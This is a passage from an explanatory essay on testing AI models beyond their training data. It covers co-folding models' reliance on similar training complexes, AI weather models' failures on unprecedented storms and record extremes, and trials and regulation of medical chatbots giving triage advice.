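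Similarity here is the share of the binding pocket that matches a training example, multiplied by how closely the two ligands overlap in shape and chemical features. If 80% of the pocket matches and the ligands overlap by 50%, the similarity is 40 out of 100. A prediction counts as correct if the ligand is within 2 Å of its measured position and the distances between ligand and protein are also accurate.

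All four models tested became less accurate as similarity to the training data fell. About 75% of the ligands in the benchmark had a similarity above 50, as did 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters. AlphaFold 3's high score on PoseBusters therefore mostly reflects its accuracy on complexes similar to those it was trained on.

Unfamiliar complexes might be harder to predict, so Škrinjar and colleagues gave a docking program the measured shape of each protein and the location of its pocket. The program did about equally well at every level of similarity to the training data, which suggests that the unfamiliar complexes are not physically harder. This test is a good control but not a fair comparison with AlphaFold 3, since no user has the measured shape in advance.

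Another baseline found the most similar training complex and copied the ligand's position from it, with small adjustments. When scored only on the ligand's position, it came quite close to AlphaFold 3 on familiar cases. It can't be used in practice because it needed the true answer to choose the best complex to copy, but it shows that a high score on familiar cases requires little more than finding a good match.

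Reviewers of the 2025 preprint *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* asked whether the benchmark overlapped with the structures that AlphaFold 3's developers used to choose between versions of their model. Such an overlap would make AlphaFold 3 look better than it is, so it wouldn't explain the poor results on unfamiliar cases.

More data of the same kind has not solved the problem. Boltz-2 trained on more than 25,000 additional PDB entries, which made more of the test cases familiar but didn't noticeably improve accuracy on the unfamiliar ones. Walters, in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, describes the same drop in accuracy on unfamiliar complexes in two other models, the OpenFold3 preview and PEARL. PEARL, which also trained on physics-based synthetic data, did better than earlier models but still showed the drop.

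In *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (September 2026), Jang, Kim and Ahn tested several models on a general benchmark and on the least familiar part of Runs N' Poses, and found that the gap remains large.

| Model | General benchmark | Least familiar complexes |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 61% | 29% |
| Protenix-v1 | 63% | 21% |
| ESMFold2 | 64% | 28% |

Combining the internal representations of four models raised Protenix-v1 to 26% and ESMFold2 to 29% on the unfamiliar complexes, which is no better than AlphaFold 3 alone. The unrounded percentages are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests that the test set had only 90 complexes and that AlphaFold 3 beat ESMFold2 by just one of them.

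In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) used a sampling method from physics to find both the common and the rare shapes that Boltz-2 can generate. For several proteins, the model produced realistic changes of shape, but it favoured shapes close to the crystal structures in its training data. Hasyim takes this as evidence of both learned physics and memorization.

Similarity is also an important control when models predict how strongly a drug binds. *MIRAGE* (2026) split the data randomly into training and test sets and found a correlation of 0.588 between co-folding models' predictions and measured binding strengths. Predicting the average for each protein family gave 0.564. A simple model given no information about the drug did better than both, at 0.637 to 0.653, although it could not distinguish between two drugs for the same protein. When *MIRAGE* held out whole protein families,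 the simple model's correlation fell to between 0.248 and 0.330. On these held-out families, a simple model without structural input did at least as well as the co-folding models.

### Deciding which predictions to trust

A chemist with a new target needs to know whether a given prediction is right. Co-folding models give a confidence score from 0 to 1, called ipTM, for the contact between protein and ligand. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the threshold that best separated right from wrong predictions was 0.75 for Chai-1, 0.92 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.99 for Protenix. A score of 0.9 therefore suggests that a prediction is right if it came from Chai-1, but wrong if it came from AlphaFold 3 or Protenix.

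*Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) examined seven models, each of which made 25 predictions per complex. The prediction with the highest ipTM was correct 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for a prediction chosen at random. In about three quarters of cases the choice made no difference, because the 25 predictions were either all correct or all wrong.

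Agreement between the predictions was more informative. When all 25 were right, the ligand positions differed by 0.3 Å on average, and when all were wrong they differed by 3.1 Å. Broster and colleagues turned this into a score by measuring the distance δ from each predicted position to each of its three nearest neighbours:

score = 1 − average of min(δ, 2 Å) / 2 Å.

The score is 0.8 if all these distances are 0.4 Å, and 0 if they are all above 2 Å. It distinguished correct from incorrect top predictions with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.76 for ipTM. It also did better than measures of similarity to the training data, and a chemist can calculate it without knowing the correct answer.

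But predictions can agree and still be wrong. A model that always puts ATP in its usual site, even after the site has changed, would get a high score. Because the formula uses only three neighbours, a model that put a drug in one pocket 13 times and in another 12 times could also score close to 1, although at least 12 of its predictions would be wrong. Broster and colleagues tested the score on natural complexes, so repeating the test on altered complexes like those of Masters and colleagues would be useful.

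The score isn't a probability either, so a company would have to measure some structures from a new family of proteins to find out how often predictions with a score of 0.8 are right for that family. It could also use these measurements to improve the predictions, since PEARL accepts structures from a user's own project as input. Walters reports that such input made PEARL significantly more accurate in tests with public structures. The company would have to keep some measurements out of the input to check the improved predictions.

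## Weather models facing storms stronger than any in their training data

Researchers can test AI weather models unusually thoroughly, including on events unlike any in the training data, because they can check a forecast against the actual weather within days. By comparison, a laboratory may need months to find out whether a predicted protein structure is right.

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations from physics to calculate what happens next. An AI weather model learns that step from past weather. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining decades of observations with a physical model. If x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, including temperature, wind and pressure at every grid point, the network N learns

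x(t + Δt) = N(x(t)),

where Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. To forecast five days ahead in six-hour steps, a program runs the network 20 times and feeds each output back in as the next input.

### Air quality, waves and cyclone tracks

Aurora, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from Microsoft Research, extends this approach to other tasks. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues first trained it to predict the weather six hours ahead, using more than a million hours of reconstructed weather, forecasts and climate simulations (*A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, 2024; final version in *Nature*, 2025).

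Aurora's developers then fine-tuned it to forecast air pollution, using data mainly from October 2017 to May 2022 from CAMS, a European service that simulates the chemistry of the air. When tested on the next six months, Aurora matched or beat CAMS's own forecasts on 74% of the quantities and lead times tested, and ran about 50,000 times faster. The first round of training improved its forecasts by an average of 54% over those of a model trained on pollution data alone.

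For ocean waves, Aurora had to learn new quantities, such as wave height, from only six years of data. It matched or beat ECMWF's wave model on 86% of comparisons in the following year. In both tests, forecasts were scored against the physical model's own estimate after incorporating observations, so an error in that estimate could make a wrong forecast look right.

Aurora needed no new outputs to predict cyclone tracks, because a simple program can follow the point of lowest pressure through an ordinary weather forecast. For storms in 2022 and 2023, Aurora's tracks were more accurate than the official forecasts in all four regions tested. In the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific, its errors were 6% smaller one day ahead and 20% to 25% smaller two to five days ahead.

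Accurate track forecasts don't show that a model can handle an exceptional storm, because large-scale winds steer a cyclone and those winds may be ordinary even when the storm is exceptional. Unusual tracks are harder to predict. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, beat physical models on tracks overall but did worse than them on storms that turned suddenly.

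### Removing the strongest storms from training

A gray swan is a weather event that is physically possible but missing from the historical record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by deleting strong storms from the training data of the AI weather model FourCastNet.

The lower the pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. The researchers deleted every sample from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. Because this removed 25% of the data, they trained another version without a random 25% to check that the results weren't due to the smaller training set. One more version lacked strong storms only in the western Pacific, and another only in the North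 Atlantic. They trained each version five times from different random starting values, making 25 networks in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random 25%, but no strong storms | About the same |
| Strong storms everywhere | Strengthening nearly stopped around the limit of the training data |
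| Strong storms in one ocean | Storms in that ocean strengthened, but less accurately than with all the data |

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. The networks whose training data included strong storms predicted this intensification about a day late, and almost all their forecasts reached the Category 5 threshold of 970 hPa. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. People in Lee's path who relied on those forecasts would have prepared for a much weaker hurricane, with no indication in the forecasts that they were wrong.

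The networks made a similar mistake when the forecast began after a storm had already passed 988 hPa. They predicted that the storm would weaken back towards the range in their training data.

Standard tests did not reveal this problem. The networks trained without strong storms forecast global weather, weak cyclones and even the tracks of Category 5 storms about as well as the other networks did.

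The training data still contained pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released when water vapour condenses. Strong tropical cyclones in another ocean were much more useful. The networks trained without strong cyclones from one ocean predicted strengthening for every storm tested in that ocean, and for 3 of the 13 in the western Pacific they did about as well as the networks trained on all the data. FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned about strong tropical cyclones in one ocean to another, but could not extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones.

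The researchers also checked whether the forecast storms obeyed a known physical relationship. Above the layer of air near the surface, the wind speed V at a distance r from the centre of a cyclone should approximately satisfy

g × slope = V²/r + fV.

Here g is gravity, f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation, and the slope is how steeply a surface of constant pressure rises away from the centre. At 20 degrees latitude, a wind of 50 metres per second 100 kilometres from the centre requires a rise of about 2.8 metres per kilometre. The storms in ERA5 satisfied this balance, but the forecast storms violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The networks trained on all the data predicted strength much more accurately but were no better at satisfying the balance. A model can therefore forecast a storm fairly well while getting its structure wrong, and enforcing the balance might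 not help with unseen storms.

### What this implies for foundation models

FourCastNet is a single-purpose weather forecasting model. Sun and colleagues expect their result to apply to most weather foundation models too, because those also learn to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on those models.

Aurora also has broader training data. *MAUSAM* (2025), an evaluation of AI forecasts of the South Asian monsoon, lists climate simulations and several sets of physics-based forecasts among Aurora's training sources. These could include storms stronger than any that have occurred. Bodnar and colleagues found that adding more varied data improved Aurora's accuracy, especially for extreme values. If Aurora correctly forecast an unprecedented hurricane, it might have learned from a simulated one instead of extrapolating from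 weaker storms.

To find out, researchers would have to delete strong storms from all these sources and retrain the model from scratch, which they can't do with only the downloaded model. One FourCastNet network took about seven days to train on four processors, so 25 took about 700 processor-days. Aurora's first round of training took about two and a half weeks on 32 processors of the same type, or 560 processor-days. Repeating the full experiment with 25 Aurora networks would take about 14,000 processor-days.

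Another option is to add artificial extremes to the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They made small changes to its starting conditions in a weather model until the simulated storm turned towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Such storms would be useful for training only if they are physically realistic, which needs checking separately.

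### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested already trained models on real events. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, counting any value that broke the 1979 to 2017 record in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month. A single heatwave can break records at many grid points, so these are not all separate events.

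Over a whole year, three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) were mostly more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast. On record-breaking events, however, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times, as it also did in 2018. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit.

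*Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Fischer called the results a "warning shot" against replacing physical models too quickly. But the three AI models belonged to an older generation that gives a single forecast. Newer models give an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts. If 10 out of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast probability of a record is about 20%.

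In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argued that the original comparison was unfair. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature has an 80% chance of being 36°C and a 20% chance of being 42°C, and the record is 40°C. A network trained to minimize squared error should predict the average, 37.2°C, so it would not forecast a record even if it had learned the probabilities perfectly. HRES is a single physical simulation, so it could produce either temperature.

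This explains why the AI models predicted too few records, but it doesn't fully explain their larger errors. On days that reach 42°C, a forecast of the average is 4.8°C too low. A simulation that reached 42°C by chance one time in five would be 6°C too low the other four times, for a larger root mean square error of 5.4°C. So HRES probably had better information about the record days, or a tendency to predict too much heat. There is some evidence for both. HRES predicted slightly too many heat records at short lead times, and it had smaller errors than GraphCast when both models forecast a record.

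For a fairer comparison, Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles against ECMWF's physical ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also included a version of the physical ensemble statistically corrected using its past errors, because weather services normally correct their forecasts before issuing them. The second column of the table shows the reduction in Brier score, which measures squared error in probabilities, for record heat three days ahead.

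| Forecast | Reduction in Brier score | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| Physical ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% |

The AI ensembles were also better calibrated. At a lead time of three days, records occurred 1.48 times as often as the physical ensemble predicted, 0.72 times as often as its corrected version predicted, and 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted.

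The result depends partly on which data the forecasts are judged against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather, which contained 795,818 heat records. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. When they judged the forecasts against ERA5, the physical ensemble predicted records better than the two AI models at three days ahead, but not at three and a half. They therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physical ensemble's at three days and 19% better at three and a half.

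This is strong evidence that AI can forecast record heat well, but it covers only one year and one kind of extreme. It also doesn't contradict the FourCastNet experiment, because a temperature that breaks the record in London may be common in Madrid, and a model could learn about it from there, as FourCastNet did with cyclones from another place. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may still have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data.

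Newer models are still weak at forecasting cyclone strength. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that WeatherNext 2 (FGN) forecast storm position better than the physical ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. But its strongest winds were too weak at short and intermediate lead times, and the physical ensemble's were closer to the truth. One possible cause is FGN's original training data, ERA5, which also underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. FGN's developers had fine-tuned it on ECMWF's operational data, but its distribution of storm strengths was still close to ERA5's. Fine-tuning may therefore leave a model with errors from its original training data.

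### Disturbing a calm atmosphere

Researchers can also examine what an AI weather model has learned by making a change whose effects are known from physics. Hakim and Masanam (2023) did this with Pangu-Weather in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*. They started with an average winter or summer atmosphere, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. To keep it steady, they calculated how much the model would change it in one step and subtracted that change at every step. They then added a disturbance, so any movement came from that disturbance.

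One experiment with Pangu-Weather lowered the pressure in the middle of the atmosphere over the North Pacific but left the air still. Air should first flow towards the low pressure, then turn to the right because the Earth rotates, until it circles the low. In the model, the wind reached about 5 metres per second after one hour and 10 after three, and by six hours it was blowing almost parallel to the lines of equal pressure, which is roughly the right timescale for that latitude.

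In another experiment, Hakim and Masanam placed areas of low pressure of different strengths over the tropical Atlantic. The weak ones faded, while those more than about 5 hPa below their surroundings grew into hurricanes. When they removed all the water vapour from the air, a strong one quickly decayed, as it should without heat from condensation. Steady heating of the tropics and a disturbance of the Pacific jet stream also had realistic effects.

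Hakim and Masanam had expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe immediately, because nothing in the training prevented it. The results are therefore good evidence that Pangu-Weather had learned some real dynamics. But the researchers judged the responses mainly by their general pattern and didn't run the same experiments in a physical model. The disturbances weren't extreme, so the tests don't show how the model would handle an unprecedented storm.

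AI weather models also fail to reproduce the butterfly effect, in which tiny disturbances in the atmosphere grow very quickly and spread to larger scales. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that this rapid growth was missing from the AI models they trained, and cited earlier work that found it missing from Aurora. They also trained a network to predict earlier weather from later weather, and it was skilful up to 6.5 days into the past. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy information about earlier states.

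They traced both results to training data that leave out small, fast processes. Pangu-Weather has separate networks for 24-hour and one-hour steps. When they ran the one-hour network continuously, small disturbances grew more like those in a physical model, but useful forecasts lasted only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour network. As with the planetary orbits, the more physically realistic model made worse forecasts. A weather service might reasonably choose the 24-hour network, but it is the wrong choice for studying how small disturbances grow.

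### Putting a forecast into use

The 299 failure-free trials calculated earlier would take about ten months at one forecast per day. In practice they would take longer, because the weather on consecutive days is similar. A forecast doesn't change the weather, so an unused forecast provides as much evidence about accuracy as one people act on.

Testing a model on rare events takes much longer. The world has about six Category 5 cyclones a year, so observing 299 would take about 50 years. A trial lasting a year or two can show that a model forecasts ordinary weather well, but for the strongest storms it has to be combined with tests on past events and experiments like Sun's.

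Weather services can introduce AI gradually by running it beside a physical model. ECMWF began publishing experimental forecasts from its own AI model, AIFS, in 2023, while its physical model remained the operational system. It made AIFS operational in February 2025 and kept running the physical model.

The National Academies set out a more formal process for uses such as controlling a fusion reactor or an electricity grid:

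1. Specify the task, the operating conditions and the required accuracy, stability and speed before testing.
2. Test the model with a detailed simulator of the system.
3. Test it on the hardware that will run it.
4. Run it in the live system in "shadow mode", in which engineers record its outputs but the model controls nothing.
5. Give it control only if it has met the criteria, and keep a certified backup controller ready to take over.
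6. Qualify it again after any change to the data, model, controller or operating conditions.

Engineers can keep a model that fails under some conditions by limiting it to the conditions where the evidence is good enough, or by returning it to an advisory role or shadow mode until they have fixed the problem. The criteria become stricter as the stakes rise.

| Use | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Exploratory science | Repeatable results that are consistent with physics |
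| Regulatory decisions | Full records of data and training, and calibrated estimates of uncertainty |
| Real-time control | Guaranteed response times, tests of the whole control system, and a safe fallback |

A weather service could trigger a fallback by checking for inputs outside the training data, as the National Academies recommend, but this check would have caught only some of the failures in the FourCastNet experiment. When a forecast began after the storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, the input was already outside the training range. When it began a day earlier, the input was still within that range, and the model failed later as the storm strengthened. The service could catch more of these failures by comparing the AI forecast with one from a physics-based model and alerting a forecaster whenever the two differ on a storm's strength.

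## General chatbots giving medical advice, and what regulators require to be tested

A company whose chatbot gives medical advice usually doesn't learn what happened to the person who asked, so most of the evidence about whether the advice is right has to come from deliberate tests.

Suppose a hospital validates a language model for summarizing medical papers by comparing a few hundred summaries with the originals, and finds few errors. Then a doctor pastes in a patient's history, and the model replies with a diagnosis. The hospital's test showed that the model can shorten a text without changing its meaning. A diagnosis also depends on facts that the history leaves out and on how quickly the patient might get worse, and the hospital did not test whether the model can account for these.

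When Moor and colleagues proposed "generalist medical AI" in *Nature* in 2023, they named validation as a central difficulty, because users could give such a model tasks that nobody had tried before. Members of the public now do this. ChatGPT receives more than 40 million healthcare questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

### A randomized trial with members of the public

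Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about their symptoms. They released the study as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

Doctors wrote ten scenarios for the trial, including one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out and one about a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath (University of Oxford, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026). Participants had to work out what the condition might be and what to do next, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

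heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that researchers recruited 1,298 people in Great Britain and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. The fourth, a control group, could use any other source, and most of its members used a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
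|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | At most 34.5% | About 43% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

People who used the chatbots were significantly worse at naming a relevant condition than the control group, who didn't use them. Without that comparison, the chatbots might have seemed to help a little. Chatbot users were no better or worse than the control group at choosing the next step, which matters more to a patient than the name of the disease. The models often got that step wrong even when tested alone.

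Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise that the comparison with the models alone was somewhat misleading, because people with relevant expertise had probably written those queries. This is a fair objection to treating 94.9% as what a chatbot could achieve with the public. It doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, because participants were randomly assigned to the groups. A bigger limitation is that the participants weren't ill but described symptoms they had read about, and someone in pain might describe their own symptoms better or worse.

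### Where the conversations failed

Participants often gave the chatbots incomplete information, and the chatbots named a relevant condition in only 65% to 73% of conversations. Even when a chatbot named one, many participants failed to pick it out of the reply. Replies often mixed good and bad suggestions, which participants struggled to tell apart.

The second loss was at least as large as the first. If we take 69%, the middle of that range, about 26 percentage points were lost before the chatbot named a relevant condition and about 34 afterwards. More medical knowledge would therefore have made little difference. If the model could have named a relevant condition in every scenario, instead of 94.9% of them, and nothing else had changed, the participants' score would have risen from 34.5% to about 36%.

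Two of the conversations with GPT-4o concerned the same emergency, a bleed around the brain. Both participants mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One reported having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised seeking immediate medical attention. The other reported a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room, advice that could have been fatal.

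Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that nobody knows why such subtle changes in wording had such a large effect. In this case, though, the difference was medically important, because a headache that starts suddenly is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, and the word "terrible" doesn't convey suddenness. A good doctor would have asked how the headache began before recommending rest.

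### What exam questions leave out

Bean and colleagues also compared users' results with the models' scores on MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models scored higher on MedQA than people using the models scored in the study. In some cases, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark while its users scored below 20%.

In a medical exam question, someone has already selected the relevant facts, put them into medical language and narrowed the possible answers to a handful. Patients don't do this for a chatbot. An exam also can't show whether a model would ask for a missing fact or whether a frightened person would understand its advice, and it usually penalizes a harmless mistake as much as a potentially fatal one.

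*Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 representative studies of models that interpret medical images and found that human experts had evaluated the output in only four. Four studies, including one of the four with expert evaluation, used BLEU or ROUGE, which score a generated text by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference text. A report with the wrong finding could still score well, because "there is no sign of a fracture" and "there is a sign of a fracture" share nearly all their words. The 13 studies are only a sample, and most of the models in them are several years old.

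### Changing one detail at a time

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how changes to a question affected its advice. They wrote two versions of each of 30 cases, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, for example because of insurance. This produced 960 questions. For each one, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

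Race and sex had no significant effect, although the data were too sparse to rule out a meaningful one. In borderline cases, reassurance from family or friends raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Nearly all of the shifted recommendations were still medically acceptable.

A more worrying result involved a patient with suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 variants that described only the symptoms, but in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results, even though normal results don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. Testing only one version of the question could have missed this failure.

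The most widely reported result was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended care that was not urgent enough. That figure comes from 33 of 64 responses, but these were all to variants of only four cases, which described two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32.

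Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 responses lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health would fail in real emergencies, because the cases weren't a random sample of the emergencies people ask about. The asthma result still matters because, in one explanation, ChatGPT Health identified a sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences.

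### How the format changes the score

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, questioned the rule that the model had to answer with one of four letters. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they tested other models. They first wrote their own asthma case and asked each model about it 25 times with the four letters and 25 times letting it answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care, but recommended emergency care all 25 times in its own words. GPT-5.2 recommended it 4 times with the letters and all 25 times in its own words. Two Claude models were right all 25 times in both formats.

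They then gave the original 60 cases to six models and compared several formats. In some formats, they rewrote the case as a patient might describe it, without adding or removing facts.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |
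| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

This time, free text made the models look worse. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as judges, converting each free-text answer into one of the four letters. Every answer they counted as under-triaged had recommended same-day care. The scale has no level for that, so they recorded it as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many free-text answers also told the patient to check something first and to seek more urgent care depending on the result, which a single-message test can't follow up.

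This shows that the same models can appear to miss one emergency in six or one in two, depending on how researchers collect and score the answers. It doesn't show that the models are safe in an emergency, because an appointment later the same day may be too late for someone with severe asthma. The answer key is also uncertain. When a doctor reviewed 15 of the hardest answers, the doctor's own choice of urgency fell within the key's accepted range for only six.

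### Trials and evaluations of newer systems

The chatbots in the Oxford trial dated from 2024, and some later results are much better. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE with 100 real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. AMIE uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, with no medical fine-tuning but with detailed instructions for leading a consultation. It asks about the symptoms, looks for gaps in the information, and summarizes what it has understood so that the patient can correct it. These steps are designed to prevent the kind of omission that was common in the Oxford trial.

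Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and their doctor received a transcript. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in each patient's records. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included it in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Specialist raters, who didn't know which plans came from AMIE, rated its diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans as similar to the doctors'. The doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

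A doctor watched all 100 chats and never had to stop one. By the formula used earlier for trials without a failure, this rules out only stop rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. The clinic had excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The doctors could read AMIE's list before the appointment, so the list may have influenced some of the final diagnoses that the researchers used to score it.

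AMIE had already done well with trained actors playing patients. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that manages a disease over several visits and consults clinical guidelines and lists of approved drugs.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a much larger trial of PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history before a specialist appointment and writes a report for the specialist. Researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used it alone and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it. Patients found communication easier, and specialists rated the coordination of care much higher. Help from staff made no difference to the outcomes, so patients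 seem to have managed well by themselves. But shorter consultations and higher ratings don't show that patients received better diagnoses.

In both trials, the patient went on to see a doctor. Neither tested the more common situation in which someone at home asks a general chatbot whether they need a doctor.

Evaluations without real patients suggest that current general models make serious mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three rated some cases as less urgent than they were and made major safety errors, particularly in acute and high-risk situations.

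*Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) cites NOHARM, a study that scored models on 100 clinical cases using the judgements of 29 doctors. The share of responses with the potential for severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. No patient followed the advice, so the study did not measure actual harm. Whether 8.9% is high depends on how often doctors would give harmful answers to the same cases.

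### How regulators connect evidence to a use

Regulators make validation manageable by requiring a company to say what its product is for. In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the FDA judges intent from evidence such as the company's claims and the product's design. The maker of IDx-DR, the eye-screening system described earlier, claimed one use and ran a trial of it. The same rules don't require a company that sells a model for summarizing papers to test the model's diagnoses, even if it could make them.

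The usual route to market also depends on intended use. About 96.7% of AI devices in the United States reached the market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026). The existing device must have the same intended use, so a chatbot that answers any medical question has no obvious device to match.

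The FDA applies similar reasoning to AI in drug development. Its draft guidance of January 2025 covers models whose results help to show that a drug is safe, effective or well made, and sets out seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's context of use.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.
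4. Plan how to show that the model is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

In one example from the guidance, a company is testing a drug with a life-threatening side effect. It wants a model to identify trial participants at low risk, who could go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. The decision relies entirely on the model and a mistake could kill someone, so the company needs strong evidence. If the evidence falls short, the company can add another source of information so that the decision relies less on the model, or it can narrow the context of use.

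The guidance doesn't cover drug discovery, so a chemist doesn't have to go through these steps when using a co-folding model to choose which molecules to make. Any resulting drug still has to pass its own trials.

AI models also change more often than most medical devices. Under guidance that the FDA finalized in December 2024, a company can ask the agency to approve future changes in advance. The company describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, the maker of an eye-screening system could plan to retrain the system for a second camera and state what accuracy the new version must reach. If the new version met that requirement, the maker could release it without a new application. The company must be able to foresee the changes, and they must keep the device within its intended use, so this process doesn't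 help with a new ability that users discover after an update.

The European Union's AI Act classifies most healthcare AI as high-risk, including systems for triage and diagnosis. Hekler and Buettner explain that companies will have to assess such a system before selling it and provide instructions that cover its accuracy, known risks and performance for specific groups of patients. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

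### Generative devices at the end of 2026

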